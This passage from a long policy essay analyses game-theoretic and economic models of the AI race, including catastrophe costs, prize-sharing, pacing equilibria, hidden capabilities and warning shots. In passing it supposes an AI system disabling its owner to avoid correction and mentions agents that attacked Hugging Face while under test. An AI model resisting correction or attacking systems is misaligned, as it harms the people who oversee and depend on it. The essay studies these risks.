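They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but by these numbers a state still never does worse by racing. It gets 3 either way if its rival holds back, and if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The prize would have to be slightly smaller for holding back to be the better response to a rival that holds back.

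Under the revised figures, a mutual race is also better than defeat. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say in a footnote that extinction may be substantially worse than a rival's dominance, but they set this aside. If each additional racer greatly increased the danger, a mutual race could become worse than defeat, and a state would do better to hold back even while its rival raced. They decline to say what a state should do if it were certain its rival would race regardless.

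People who doubt that leading in AI would bring a decisive advantage may also have less reason to fear ruin. An AI system that could not defeat a rival's armed forces might not be able to defeat humanity either. This reasoning applies best to doubts about what AI can do. It applies less well to the argument that a rival could steal the leader's model, because theft would cancel the leader's advantage but leave two countries with a dangerous system.

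### What people would pay to avoid ruin

Economists have tried to measure how much people fear catastrophe by what they would give up to prevent it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, starts with the roughly $10 million that American agencies assign to a life when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000, more than a year's output per person in the United States. He notes that Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3 percent.

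Jones's main example assumes a one-time 1 percent risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. People who care only about themselves should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which would cut the risk to 0.67 percent.

Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different ones. On average, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk was 8.1 percent of GDP. In about a third of the runs it was best to spend nothing, usually because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it.

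Jones compares ruin with lost income rather than with defeat, but his dollar value for a life allows a rough comparison of ruin and defeat. Suppose a citizen values their life at $10 million and is certain their country will be defeated unless it races. If racing adds a 1 percent risk of extinction, it is worth it to them if they value avoiding defeat at more than $100,000. Many people would pay that to avoid foreign rule. At a 15 percent risk, the threshold rises to $1.5 million. So a citizen can think extinction far worse than defeat and still favour racing if the added risk is small enough.

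Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue in *The Paradox of Doom* that fear of extinction can make people less willing to prevent it, because people care less about years they may not live to see. In their model, a purely selfish person treats extinction and their own death alike, because either ends their future. Someone who cares as much about their descendants as about themselves can give less weight to their own death, because the family will carry on, but extinction would end the family too.

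Suppose a selfish person has a 1.5 percent chance of dying each year. With no danger of extinction, they value a benefit 30 years away at 64 percent of the same benefit today. If there is also a 1 percent chance of extinction each year, they value it at only 47 percent. For someone who cares about their descendants as much as themselves, in a population of constant size, the value falls from 100 to 74 percent. Prevention often costs money now and brings benefits later, so the risk of extinction makes both people less willing to pay for it.

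Jones finds the opposite. When he raises the risk from 0.5 to 1 to 2 percent, the best spending share rises from 8.3 to 15.8 to 23.2 percent. The results differ because spending in his model removes part of the risk, so each dollar saves more lives when the risk is larger. Growiec and Prettner accept that people might support a measure such as a pause if convinced it would lower the danger. In their earlier work, *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a planner acting for society would give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid even a nearly negligible long-run risk, particularly if the planner was patient and AI brought fast growth.

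Two rivals who grow more afraid of ruin will show more restraint only if they think restraint works. A government convinced that someone will build a disastrous system regardless has less reason to sacrifice anything for the future, and may prefer to enjoy whatever advantage it can get before the disaster.

### Leaders, citizens and "humanity"

Jones's model uses one representative person, so it leaves out differences in age, wealth and political power. Real people stand to lose different amounts from defeat and from ruin.

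Leaders often have more to lose from defeat than the people they govern. After the Second World War, Allied tribunals sentenced Japan's wartime prime minister and several German ministers to hang, while most of their citizens lived to see their countries rebuilt. A selfish ruler who expects to be executed after a defeat has little reason to fear extinction more, since they would die either way. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, that ruler's e is close to 1, while the citizens' may be far lower. An elected president who can expect a safe retirement has less to lose from defeat. The premise that everyone fears ruin most may therefore be least reliable for the dictators whose cooperation would matter.

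A leader's age also matters, because an 80-year-old would lose few years of life to a catastrophe two decades away, while a child would lose almost all of theirs. Leaders who love their grandchildren will take some of that loss into account, but nothing requires them to.

The $10 million figure is the value of a life in the United States. Jones treats a life as worth about 180 times a year's consumption, so at the same ratio, the life of someone who consumes $2,000 a year would be worth $360,000. That amount reflects what the person could afford to pay for safety, not how much they want to live. Adding up these values across the world would still make a danger to rich countries look far more urgent than the same danger to poor ones.

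Poor countries also have little chance of winning the race, so they might see a victory by either superpower as much the same defeat. They therefore have less to gain from haste than the leading powers. But a government whose people die of diseases that AI might help cure could reasonably object to a long pause.

Jones's selfish calculation leaves out people who are not yet born. Counting just one future generation, equal in size to the present population, nearly doubles his best spending share to 29.5 percent. In *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley warn against basing policy on the vast number of people who might one day live, because that argument would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today, which a democratic government could not impose. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already shows that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

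These differences support a criticism of the language of shared risk. Warnings that AI threatens "humanity" treat eight billion people as a single "we", but a few companies in a few countries are building the most capable systems, and their owners will collect most of the early profits. Saying that "we" are racing and "we" are in danger makes it harder to ask who is endangering whom, or who should pay to stop it. It can also make unequal harm look equal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call a risk catastrophic if it could kill 100 million people. Almost 99 percent of the world's population would survive a disaster of that size, and the survivors would probably be concentrated in the places best able to protect themselves.

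Human extinction would kill an AI company's shareholders along with everyone else, and no government could protect its own citizens from it. It is therefore accurate to say that "we" would all lose, and even people who do not care about strangers have reason to prevent it.

Even if an AI catastrophe would threaten everyone, few people can directly slow AI development. A farmer in Malawi may face the same chance of dying as the head of an AI company, but only the company head can cancel a training run. The farmer's government can demand restraint from the countries racing to build advanced AI, but it has no competing program of its own to stop.

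## Why a loss borne by all may not deter

A government could fear ruin far more than defeat and still race. If it is sure that its rival is about to deploy a dangerous system, it expects the same risk of ruin whether it goes first or second, but it can win only by going first. David Tan models this reasoning formally in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025, revised 2026) and concludes that the prospect of a worse catastrophe would not slow the race.

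Tan borrows from the economics of irreversible investment. A firm with no rivals often does best to wait even after a project becomes profitable, because it may get a better return later. Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, explains how a rival can destroy the value of waiting. If the first to invest takes everything, each firm wants to invest just before the other, and both end up investing as soon as they expect the slightest profit. In Tan's model, states deploy AGI even when they expect a loss.

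### How the cost of catastrophe drops out

In Tan's model, two states can each deploy AGI. The first to do so is the leader and the other is the follower. Deployment costs the leader an investment, I. With probability q the system is safe and yields a prize, V, of which the follower gets a share, S. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each state C. The leader's expected payoff is

(1 − S)qV − (1 − q)C − I

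and the follower's is

SqV − (1 − q)C.

The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − q)C, is in both payoffs because the disaster harms the follower too, even though it deployed nothing. When a state compares leading with following, that cost cancels. Leading is better whenever

V > I ÷ ((1 − 2S)q).

If I is 10, q is 0.8 and the winner takes everything, so that S is 0, the threshold is 10 ÷ 0.8 = 12.5. A state that expects a prize of 13 would rather lead than follow, whether it would lose 100 or 1,000 in the catastrophe.

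The chance of disaster still matters a little, since a failed system brings no prize. If q fell to 0.5, the threshold would rise to 20. But the size of the disaster makes no difference. The same is true in the model that Abraham and colleagues built for RAND when the other country has already accelerated.

Tan argues that adding more racers would not change the result, because C would be in every racer's payoffs. He lists as a limitation the assumption that both states lose the same amount, but the cancellation does not depend on it. Each state compares its own loss as leader with its own loss as follower, so its rival could lose ten times as much without affecting the comparison.

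The cancellation fails if leading makes a state's own loss larger. This could happen if an AI system trying to avoid correction disabled its owner first. If the leader would lose 120 in a catastrophe and the follower 100, the threshold rises from 12.5 to 17.5. If both losses are ten times larger, the threshold rises to 62.5, so a bigger catastrophe deters again.

### Deploying at an expected loss

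A state with no rival would deploy only if it expected to gain, which requires

V > (I + (1 − q)C) ÷ ((1 − S)q).

Tan also asks when a planner who cared equally about both states would deploy. The planner counts the catastrophe twice, once for each state. The table gives the smallest prize that would justify deployment by each standard, with I, q and S as before.

| Deployment is worthwhile if V exceeds | C = 100 | C = 1,000 |
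|---|---|---|
| For a state that compares leading with following | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| For a state that weighs only its own gain and loss | 37.5 | 262.5 |
| For both states together | 62.5 | 512.5 |

Tan calls the gap between the first two rows the "suicide region". When the prize falls in this gap, a state expects to lose by deploying but deploys anyway because following would be worse. The gap is 25 wide when C is 100 and 250 wide when C is 1,000, so a worse catastrophe enlarges the range of prizes for which states race at an expected loss. Tan's Proposition 3 has a sign error. He subtracts the higher threshold from the lower one and says the difference increases with C, but it falls as the gap widens.

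The second and third rows differ for a more ordinary reason. Even a leader that gives full weight to its own ruin ignores the harm to the other state, so it deploys earlier than the planner would.

The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, which explains the suicide region to a policy audience, attributes the race to states that regard certain defeat as worse than a probable catastrophe. In Tan's model, states can race without that preference. When S is 0, a follower gets 0 if its rival succeeds and loses 100 or more in a catastrophe. These states regard catastrophe as far worse than defeat, as the argument for coordination requires, and they still race. If defeat were also a loss to them, they would race for even smaller prizes.

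In a separate model from *Competitively Irresponsible* (2025), recklessness is also a lasting feature of competition when a technology might "blow up" but gives whoever has it a strong advantage. The paper uses "catastrophic" broadly, to include severe harm to society that kills nobody.

Tan cites as evidence for his model that the United States and China sped up their AI work in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of existential risk. This evidence is weak, because governments that had ignored the warnings would have done the same.

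### The saviour premium

So far both states' systems have been equally safe. Tan then considers a state that believes its own system is safer than its rival's. If it follows, it still faces a catastrophe, and a likelier one than if it had led. It now prefers to lead whenever

V > (I − (own q − rival's q) × C) ÷ own q.

Tan calls the added incentive, (own q − rival's q) × C, the "saviour premium". C is back in the calculation, but a larger C now gives the state more reason to go faster. Suppose a state puts its own q at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.75. When C is 100, the premium is 5 and the threshold falls from 12.5 to 6.25. When C is 1,000, the premium is 50 and the threshold is below zero, so the state would deploy a system that brought it no prize to stop its rival from deploying a slightly more dangerous one.

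By this logic, the people most afraid of AI could become the most eager to build it if they trust themselves more than their competitors. Tan cites the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have each justified taking part in the race partly by arguing that leaving it to others would be more dangerous. A company that reasons this way may be sincere, but two rivals cannot each be safer than the other, and if both believe they are, both will rush to build AI.

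Under the same formula, a state that believes its own system is less safe than its rival's has a reason to hold back. If it puts its own q at 0.75 and its rival's at 0.8, its threshold rises from 20 when C is 100 to 80 when C is 1,000. A safety comparison that both states trusted would therefore remove the premium for at least one of them, and might make that state more cautious than if the two systems were equally safe. However, it would be difficult to persuade a government that its own engineers are less careful than its rival's.

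### The contrast with nuclear weapons

During the Cold War, the prospect of a more destructive war was supposed to make each side more reluctant to strike. Tan represents this with a state that considers a nuclear first strike. Let a be the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's ability to retaliate. If the state waits, peace continues and it gets about 0. It therefore strikes only if the gain from a successful strike exceeds

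(I + (1 − a)C) ÷ a.

If I is 10 and a is 0.8, this threshold is 37.5 when C is 100 and 262.5 when C is 1,000. If missile submarines then reduce a to 0.1 while C stays at 1,000, the threshold rises to 9,100. Both a worse war and a more secure arsenal make striking less attractive.

The first two of these figures also appear in the table above, as the thresholds for a state that weighs only its own gain and loss, because the formulas are identical when S is 0. Tan reaches opposite conclusions about nuclear weapons and AGI because he assumes that nobody attacks a nuclear power that waits, but that when a state holds back from deploying AGI, its rival always deploys it.

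Like Hunter Ash, Tan argues that a follower cannot retaliate, and he adds that its waiting does not make catastrophe less likely. Both points are reasonable if the rival is going to deploy, but they don't give the rival a reason to deploy, since it would also be taking a 20 percent risk of ruin.

Nuclear rivals can also come to expect the worst of each other. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether two rational players could become more likely to attack because each feared what the other was afraid of. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* gives illustrative payoffs for a nuclear standoff in which this could happen. Each side gets 0 if neither strikes. If only one side strikes, it gets −2 because its victim retaliates, and the victim gets −5. If both strike, each gets −4.

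With these payoffs, a state should hold back only if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that its enemy will also hold back. Deterrence by retaliation therefore also depends on what each side expects the other to do, though secure arsenals make it much easier to expect restraint.

### If neither side deploys

Tan compares leading with following but does not give a payoff for the outcome in which neither state deploys. The arithmetic that follows is not Tan's. It adds this outcome, with an assumed payoff of 0 for each state because nothing changes. If both states try to deploy, each is equally likely to be first. The table gives one state's expected payoffs for a prize of 20 and a C of 100, which is inside the suicide region.

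| | Rival waits | Rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| **Waits** | 0 | −20 |
| **Deploys** | −14 | −17 |

The leader expects 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 100 − 10 = −14 and the follower expects −0.2 × 100 = −20, an average of −17.

This is a trust dilemma. If the rival deploys, deploying is better than waiting, as Tan says, but if the rival waits, deploying yields −14 and waiting yields 0. If p is the probability that the rival waits, the expected payoff is −20(1 − p) from waiting and −14p − 17(1 − p) from deploying. Waiting is therefore better when p exceeds 3/17, or about 18 percent.

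When C is 1,000, leading yields −194, following −200, and a simultaneous attempt −197. Waiting is now better once p exceeds 3/197, or about 1.5 percent. C cancels out of the comparison only for a state that is sure its rival will deploy. A worse catastrophe gives a state with even slight doubts a strong reason to wait.

The result mostly holds if states also dread defeat. Suppose losing to a rival's safe system counts as a loss of 20, equal in size to the gain from winning. The required confidence rises to 44 percent when C is 100, but is still only about 5 percent when C is 1,000.

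The suicide region is the set of prizes for which leading is better than following but worse than leaving things as they are, so every prize in it creates a trust dilemma. For somewhat larger prizes, deploying is better even if the rival waits. When C is 100, prizes between 37.5 and 62.5 produce a prisoner's dilemma. Above 62.5, each state would rather race than have nobody deploy.

A larger C raises both of those limits. With a prize of 50, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma when C is 100 and in a trust dilemma when C is 1,000. Tan takes the wider suicide region as a sign that fear of catastrophe makes the race worse. But a larger C also widens the range of prizes for which two states could both hold back without either wanting to cheat.

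They need more confidence in each other as the prize nears the top of that range. When C is 100, each state must be at least 54 percent sure that its rival will wait if the prize is 30, and at least 96 percent sure if it is 37. Both states would also have to judge V, C and q correctly.

Tan thinks voluntary agreements to pause would probably fail because they leave the payoffs unchanged. That is a good objection in a prisoner's dilemma, but in a trust dilemma an agreement can still work if it makes each side more confident that the other will wait.

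### Why firms sometimes wait for each other

Economists have found similar outcomes in the kind of model that Tan adapts. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, studied two firms deciding when to adopt an innovation. Fear that its rival will adopt first can drive a firm to adopt early. But if the gain from adopting first is small enough, both firms can also end up adopting late, which is better for both.

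Weeds found that two firms competing for a patent may invest later than a firm with no competitor would. Without signing any agreement, each holds back for fear of starting a race, because it knows that its own investment would make delay less valuable to its rival and lead the rival to invest sooner. She compares them to long-distance runners who stay in a pack at a moderate pace until one breaks away near the end and the sprint begins.

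Mutual waiting is not always possible, however. *Preemptive Investment under Uncertainty* (2015) finds that when the first investor has an advantage, mutual waiting requires the first investment to leave the follower worse off than before anyone invested. Suppose that two firms are considering a new market where neither earns anything yet. If one enters, the other still earns nothing there for the time being, so it loses no existing income. A firm with a first-mover advantage then has no reason to let the other go first, and at least one of them will hurry to enter. If the first investment instead takes customers from the follower's existing business, both firms have existing income to protect and may be able to wait.

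In an AGI race, the shared catastrophe does this kind of harm. With an S of 0 and no risk of catastrophe, the follower in Tan's model gets 0, the same as if neither state had deployed. With a C of 100, it expects −20. So the expected loss from catastrophe, which cancels when a state compares leading with following, also makes both states prefer that nobody lead. Harm to the follower is not enough to keep both states waiting, since the prize must also be small enough that neither is tempted to deploy alone.

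### When waiting makes the system safer

The test above supposed that waiting changes nothing. In Tan's model, time spent on safety research raises q, quickly at first and then more slowly:

q = 1 − e^(−learning rate × years of research).

At a learning rate of 0.2 a year, q reaches 0.8 after about eight years and 0.95 after fifteen. This rise in q is a good reason to wait, but it can also lead a state to stop waiting. In an example that again uses figures other than Tan's, the prize stays at 20 and C at 100. A state that deploys alone then expects to gain once q passes 0.917, after about 12.4 years.

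If both states expect a rush at that point, each has an even chance of leading and an expected payoff of about −4. A state could do better by deploying a little earlier, when q is 0.9, because it would be certain to lead and its expected payoff would be −2. But its rival can work this out too and deploy even earlier. If both states follow this reasoning all the way back, they deploy now, when q is only 0.8 and the leader's expected payoff is −14.

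Real governments may not reason so many steps ahead, and they do not know q to two decimal places. A larger C also delays the point at which deploying alone becomes tempting, to about 23 years of research when C is 1,000. But a promise to wait until AGI is safe enough becomes harder to keep as safety improves, because deploying alone becomes worthwhile for one state before deploying together is worthwhile for both. Without some other reason to hold back, each state may doubt that its rival will wait to the end, and Tan's pessimistic assumption then becomes reasonable.

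### Making it less attractive to be first

Tan proposes two ways of changing the payoffs. One is to impose a cost on the leader that the follower does not share, so that it cannot cancel out. Before deploying, a developer would have to hand over a large sum, either to an independent custodian or through a catastrophe bond. It would get the money back if its system proved safe, and lose it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not a disaster followed. The developer would have to pay in advance because nobody would be left to collect a fine after human extinction.

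Call this deposit K. Tan subtracts (1 − q)K from the leader's payoff and leaves the follower's alone. Leading is then better than following only if

V > (I + (1 − q)K) ÷ ((1 − 2S)q).

When S is 0, a deposit K of 2C makes this threshold equal to the planner's. If C is 100, a deposit of 200 raises the threshold from 12.5 to 62.5, and a deposit of 100 raises it to 37.5, which closes the suicide region as a state with no rival would see it. Tan acknowledges that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and he thinks the idea is more useful for severe disasters that people would survive. A smaller deposit would still narrow the region.

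In Tan's formula, the leader loses the deposit only if its system fails, which has a 20 percent chance in the example, but in his description it loses the deposit whenever it deploys without a certificate. Under the rule he describes, a deposit of 40 would have the same effect as the 200 in the formula. The scheme would be much more affordable, but it would depend heavily on the honesty and competence of whoever issued the certificates.

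A state that expects complete dominance might also consider it worth the forfeit. Tan's other proposal addresses this by guaranteeing the follower a share of the prize. When I is 10 and q is 0.8, the threshold for leading rises as follows.

| Follower's share, S | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading beats following if V exceeds | 12.5 | 15.6 | 25 | 62.5 | 125 | Never |

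Small shares do very little. To find the share needed, Tan sets the threshold for leading equal to the planner's:

I ÷ ((1 − 2S)q) = (I + 2(1 − q)C) ÷ q.

Solving for S gives

S = (1 − q)C ÷ (I + 2(1 − q)C).

The follower must receive 20 ÷ 50 = 0.40 of the prize when C is 100, and 200 ÷ 410, or about 0.49, when C is 1,000. At these shares, a state prefers to lead only if it expects to gain by leading, so the suicide region disappears.

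The required share approaches one half as C grows but never reaches it. With an equal split, the leader pays for the investment and gets no more than the follower, so each state would rather the other went first, even if the system is safe. Tan thinks sharing too much is better than sharing too little, because the benefits lost to delay are finite and recoverable while extinction is neither. This is true of humanity as a whole, but less true of a patient who dies before AGI can help find a cure.

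Prize-sharing would also help with the problem of waiting for safety. With a prize of 20 and a share of 0.25, leading is never better than following, however high q rises, so neither state gains by going slightly earlier than the other. But the follower would have to believe that the winner would share the prize.

Tan would combine sharing with verification, because checks on a rival's progress can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on its stage. If inspectors can show that the laggard is years from deploying anything, the leader can take the time to make its system safe. But if they show that the leader is weeks from success, the laggard may deploy an unsafe system at once rather than lose everything. A guaranteed share would give the laggard a reason to hold back.

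## How restraint holds or fails over time

In the models by Tan, RAND, and Roussel and colleagues, each side makes one decision, but real developers decide again every month. A company can slow its research, watch its competitor, and speed up again if the competitor doesn't follow. It then loses a few weeks rather than the whole race. Cheating also brings less advantage, because a rival that notices can speed up too.

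Facing the same choice repeatedly doesn't always help rivals show restraint, and in Root's model it made the rivalry worse. Whether it helps depends largely on how dangerous racing is and on whether each side can see what the other is doing in time to respond.

### A race against a moving safety line

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study *pacing*, which means holding AI capabilities to the speed at which safety work advances. In their model, two firms each choose a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the fastest possible) and can change it at any time. Safety work advances at a constant speed, g, also between 0 and 1.

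There is no danger while both firms' capabilities stay within what safety work can handle. Once the more advanced firm exceeds that level, a disaster can occur that permanently ends both firms' profits. The *hazard rate*, h, is the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has yet happened.

Only the leader's capability affects the hazard, so a firm that is behind can race to catch up without adding any danger. A leader that has passed the safety line remains dangerous even if it pauses, because its existing systems are still in use.

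A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. Each firm wants to be ahead, but both earn more when they advance together.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. Under the racing strategy, a firm goes at full speed whatever happens. Under the pacing strategy, tied firms race up to the safety line and then advance along it at speed g. If they are already a little past the line, they pause until safety catches up. A firm that falls behind races until it draws level. The leader does whatever is most profitable, which may mean waiting for its rival, racing a little further first, or never waiting.

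### Three levels of hazard

If h is the same everywhere past the safety line, the outcome depends on two cutoffs.

| Hazard rate | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
| Between the cutoffs, or equal to either | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not the racing strategy |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth both firms get when both race rather than pace. The upper cutoff is the growth a leader gives up by slowing down while its rival keeps racing. It is higher because the rival's progress hurts the leader whether or not the leader slows down. When the hazard increases with distance past the line, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into an equivalent constant hazard and use the same cutoffs.

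Suppose the firms discount future profits at 0.2 a year, joint racing makes each firm's profits grow at 0.1 a year (α − β), and g is 0.5. If both firms start level on the safety line and pace, their profits grow at 0.05 a year with no risk. Pacing is therefore worth

1 ÷ (0.2 − 0.05) = 6.67

times a firm's current annual profit. Racing forever is worth 1 ÷ (0.2 − 0.1 + h), which gives these values:

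| h | Both race forever | Both pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 8.33 | 6.67 |
| 0.05 | 6.67 | 6.67 |
| 0.10 | 5.00 | 6.67 |

Racing forever always ends in disaster, but when h, the annual probability of disaster, is 0.02, the disaster takes 50 years on average to arrive. Firms that discount the future this heavily prefer the faster growth from racing. The lower cutoff is h = 0.05, where racing and restraint are worth the same to them.

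When h is 0.10, both firms prefer pacing, but whether racing also remains an equilibrium depends on α. If α is 0.15 and β is 0.05, the upper cutoff is 0.075, which is below h, so racing is no longer an equilibrium. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, the cutoff is 0.15, so racing is still an equilibrium. Joint growth is 0.1 in both cases, but the firms take more business from each other in the second, so racing can persist at higher levels of danger.

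### Why preferring restraint is not enough

Suppose the firms with an α of 0.3 had to choose a speed once and keep it forever. The next table gives one firm's payoff, calculated from Fudenberg and Koh's profit formula with h at 0.10.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm paces** | 6.67 | 2.86 |
| **Firm races** | 10.00 | 5.00 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both firms prefer joint pacing to a joint race, but joint pacing is not an equilibrium, because either firm could raise its payoff from 6.67 to 10 by racing.

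A firm gets the payoff of 10 only if its rival never reacts. When firms can see each other's progress and change speed, a firm that breaks away will have its rival racing right behind it. It can then wait for the rival and gain nothing, or keep racing for a payoff of 5. Neither option leaves it better off than pacing, so pacing becomes an equilibrium.

Racing is also still an equilibrium, as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma. Fudenberg and Koh give an example, with different figures, of a firm that is on the safety line and slightly ahead of a rival that always races. If the firm slows down until the rival catches up, it avoids risk for a while but loses its lead, and its payoff is 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. Slowing down would be the better choice if the rival paced after catching up.

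Under a harsher strategy, both firms pace until one departs from the agreed path, and then both race forever. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, this threat can sustain permanent pacing if and only if both firms prefer pacing to racing at every point on that path. In practice, a false alarm could start a race that neither firm wanted.

The most profitable form of cooperation is not always the safest. Fudenberg and Koh find that, in some cases, both firms could earn more by taking turns developing past the safety line than by pacing.

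The firms also have to start soon enough. If they are already past the line, they face the hazard throughout a pause, and their profits stop growing. In the example with the hazard h at 0.10, tied firms would pause rather than race only if safety work could catch up within about 2.3 years. Doubling the hazard to 0.20 extends the limit to about four years.

### Faster safety work

When safety progresses faster, firms lose less by pacing because they can advance faster while doing so. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example with an α of 0.3, the cutoffs fall from 0.05 and 0.15 to 0.02 and 0.06. A hazard of 0.10 now rules out the racing strategy, but a hazard of 0.05 is between the new cutoffs, so both outcomes are possible.

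With a constant hazard, both cutoffs shrink to zero as g approaches 1. But if the hazard starts at zero on the safety line and grows steadily with distance past it, Fudenberg and Koh show that racing can remain an equilibrium however close g comes to 1. When safety work moves almost as fast as the firms can, racing firms pull away from the line very slowly and face little danger for a long time. Firms then give up less by slowing down, but slowing down also prevents less harm. In the example, racing remains an equilibrium if each year's worth of full-speed work past the line adds less than about 0.03 to the hazard.

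Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, also finds that safety work is a poor substitute for slowing down. In Gan's illustrative model, when three AI companies race, AI goes from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Requiring every company to raise the share of its computing spent on safety from 5 to 25 percent lowers that chance to 53.6 percent. A common limit on research, set to maximise the companies' combined payoff, stretches the period to 69 months and lowers the chance to 4.1 percent.

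The 18 months and the 75 percent are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so these results are not forecasts. The benefit of delay also depends on Gan's assumption that each year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the later hazard by almost two thirds. If researchers learned nothing during the delay, people could spend longer exposed to the danger.

In Gan's model, if only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only part of the way and the industry gets only part of the safety benefit. Each company in the model picks a constant share of computing for research, so none can threaten to speed up again if the others don't follow.

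### Hidden capabilities

AI companies use models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh represent this as a fixed delay before a firm finds out that its rival is racing. With g at 0.5, a firm that races secretly for a year gains a lead equal to half a year of full-speed work. The rival can race once it finds out, but it cannot close the gap unless the leader slows down.

In the example with α = 0.3 and h = 0.10, cheating is worth 5 if the rival notices at once and 5.48 if the rival takes a year to notice. Cheating becomes worth more than pacing, which is worth 6.67, once the delay exceeds about four years. When h is only 0.06, pacing stops being an equilibrium once the delay exceeds about eight months. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium whatever the delay. Joint racing also remains an equilibrium at every delay, so quick detection makes restraint possible but doesn't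 guarantee it.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the delay by letting outside evaluators work inside the companies and report on unreleased models. Their calculation assumes that a model creates no risk until it is released. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested, so some of the risk may come while the capability is hidden.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier model, gives a reason to be careful about transparency. In this model, only further development is dangerous, and a firm that stops can never restart, so it cannot threaten to resume if its rival carries on. With the profit formula used above and a rising hazard h, both firms stop only when h reaches α, which is 0.3 in the example. In the later model, where firms were free to speed up again, pacing could hold at a hazard of 0.05. The comparison is rough because the two papers define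 risk differently, but it suggests that the option to restart can help support a pause.

In this earlier model, racing until disaster can become an equilibrium if news of a stop travels very slowly. If news travels faster, each firm is tempted to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping too. Fudenberg and Koh also let each firm suspect that its rival is a "crazy type" that will never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When trust is moderate, the firms may stop immediately or race until disaster. At that level of trust, faster detection can at first eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop early, because each firm loses little by waiting for the other, and that equilibrium returns only when detection is faster still.

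Companies could go further and publish their capability research immediately. In Gan's model, this removes any chance of getting ahead, so they all slow to the coordinated pace. Gan acknowledges that in practice companies publish late and keep some research private, and that publication would also help foreign rivals.

### From firms to states

Fudenberg and Koh model companies that maximise profits and would lose only future profits in a disaster. They suggest only in a footnote that the results might apply to the United States and China.

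In one respect, this makes the model too pessimistic. Executives would also die in an extinction, and Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they counted losses to society. In the example with h at 0.02, both firms preferred to race. If we add a loss from catastrophe, C, they prefer joint pacing once C exceeds about 18 times their current annual profit. A government that feared for its whole population could easily value the loss at more than that.

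In another respect, the model is too optimistic about states. A firm that falls behind in the model earns less but stays in business, so it can always respond later. If a government believed that a few months' lead in superintelligence would let its rival disarm it, its threat to start racing once it discovered the lead would do little to deter that rival. Competition between states would then look more like Tan's model, in which the first deployment ends the game.

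### Warning shots

An accident could change the situation before anyone reaches that point. *Preparing for a warning shot* defines a warning shot as a public display of misalignment that falls short of an existential catastrophe. It argues that early writers on AI safety were too quick to rule one out, since AI abilities have turned out to be uneven and progress may be slower than they expected.

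Tan doubts that a warning shot would slow a winner-takes-all race. His examples of warning shots include a trading system that sets off a worldwide financial crash and a power-management system that cuts electricity to hospitals. Such an event might convince both states that C is larger than they thought, but in his model a larger C leaves their choice unchanged, or makes both hurry if each thinks its own system is safer. Tan thinks an accident would help only if it led governments to change the payoffs, through deposits or prize-sharing.

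This treats an accident as evidence of how bad a disaster would be, but it would also be evidence of how likely one is. That matters a little even in Tan's model. If an accident lowered every estimate of q from 0.8 to 0.7, the prize needed in the earlier example where C is 100 would rise only from 12.5 to 14.3.

It matters more whose system failed. If both states lower their estimate only for the system that had the accident, its owner needs a prize of 28.6 before it prefers to lead. The other state would deploy for any prize, to keep the faulty system from going first. An accident that people blame on one country's carelessness could therefore speed up its rival, while one that exposed a weakness in everybody's methods would be much more useful for restraint.

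In Fudenberg and Koh's model, higher perceived danger directly helps restraint. If both firms raise their estimate of h from 0.02 to 0.10, permanent pacing goes from impossible to a possible equilibrium. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a higher C can likewise turn an unavoidable race into one that mutual trust could stop. In both models, the two sides may still go on racing if each expects the other to. A public accident can do more to change those expectations than a private change of mind, because each side can see that the other has seen it.

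Private warnings are easier to dismiss. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* (2026) describes two companies that can each detect signs of danger and decide whether to share them. A company may suspect that its rival is exaggerating the danger to slow it down. The companies also demand too much evidence before acting because they fear losing their place in the race, so they may not act even on a compelling warning.

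*Will there be warning shots?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that if a disaster did lead people to stop the AI race, it would probably be because they were already worried. People also need to know what to do after the disaster. Governments that had already worked out inspections and a plan for a pause could act while the disaster was still fresh. Without that preparation, they might spend that time arguing about whose fault it was.

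### The four models compared

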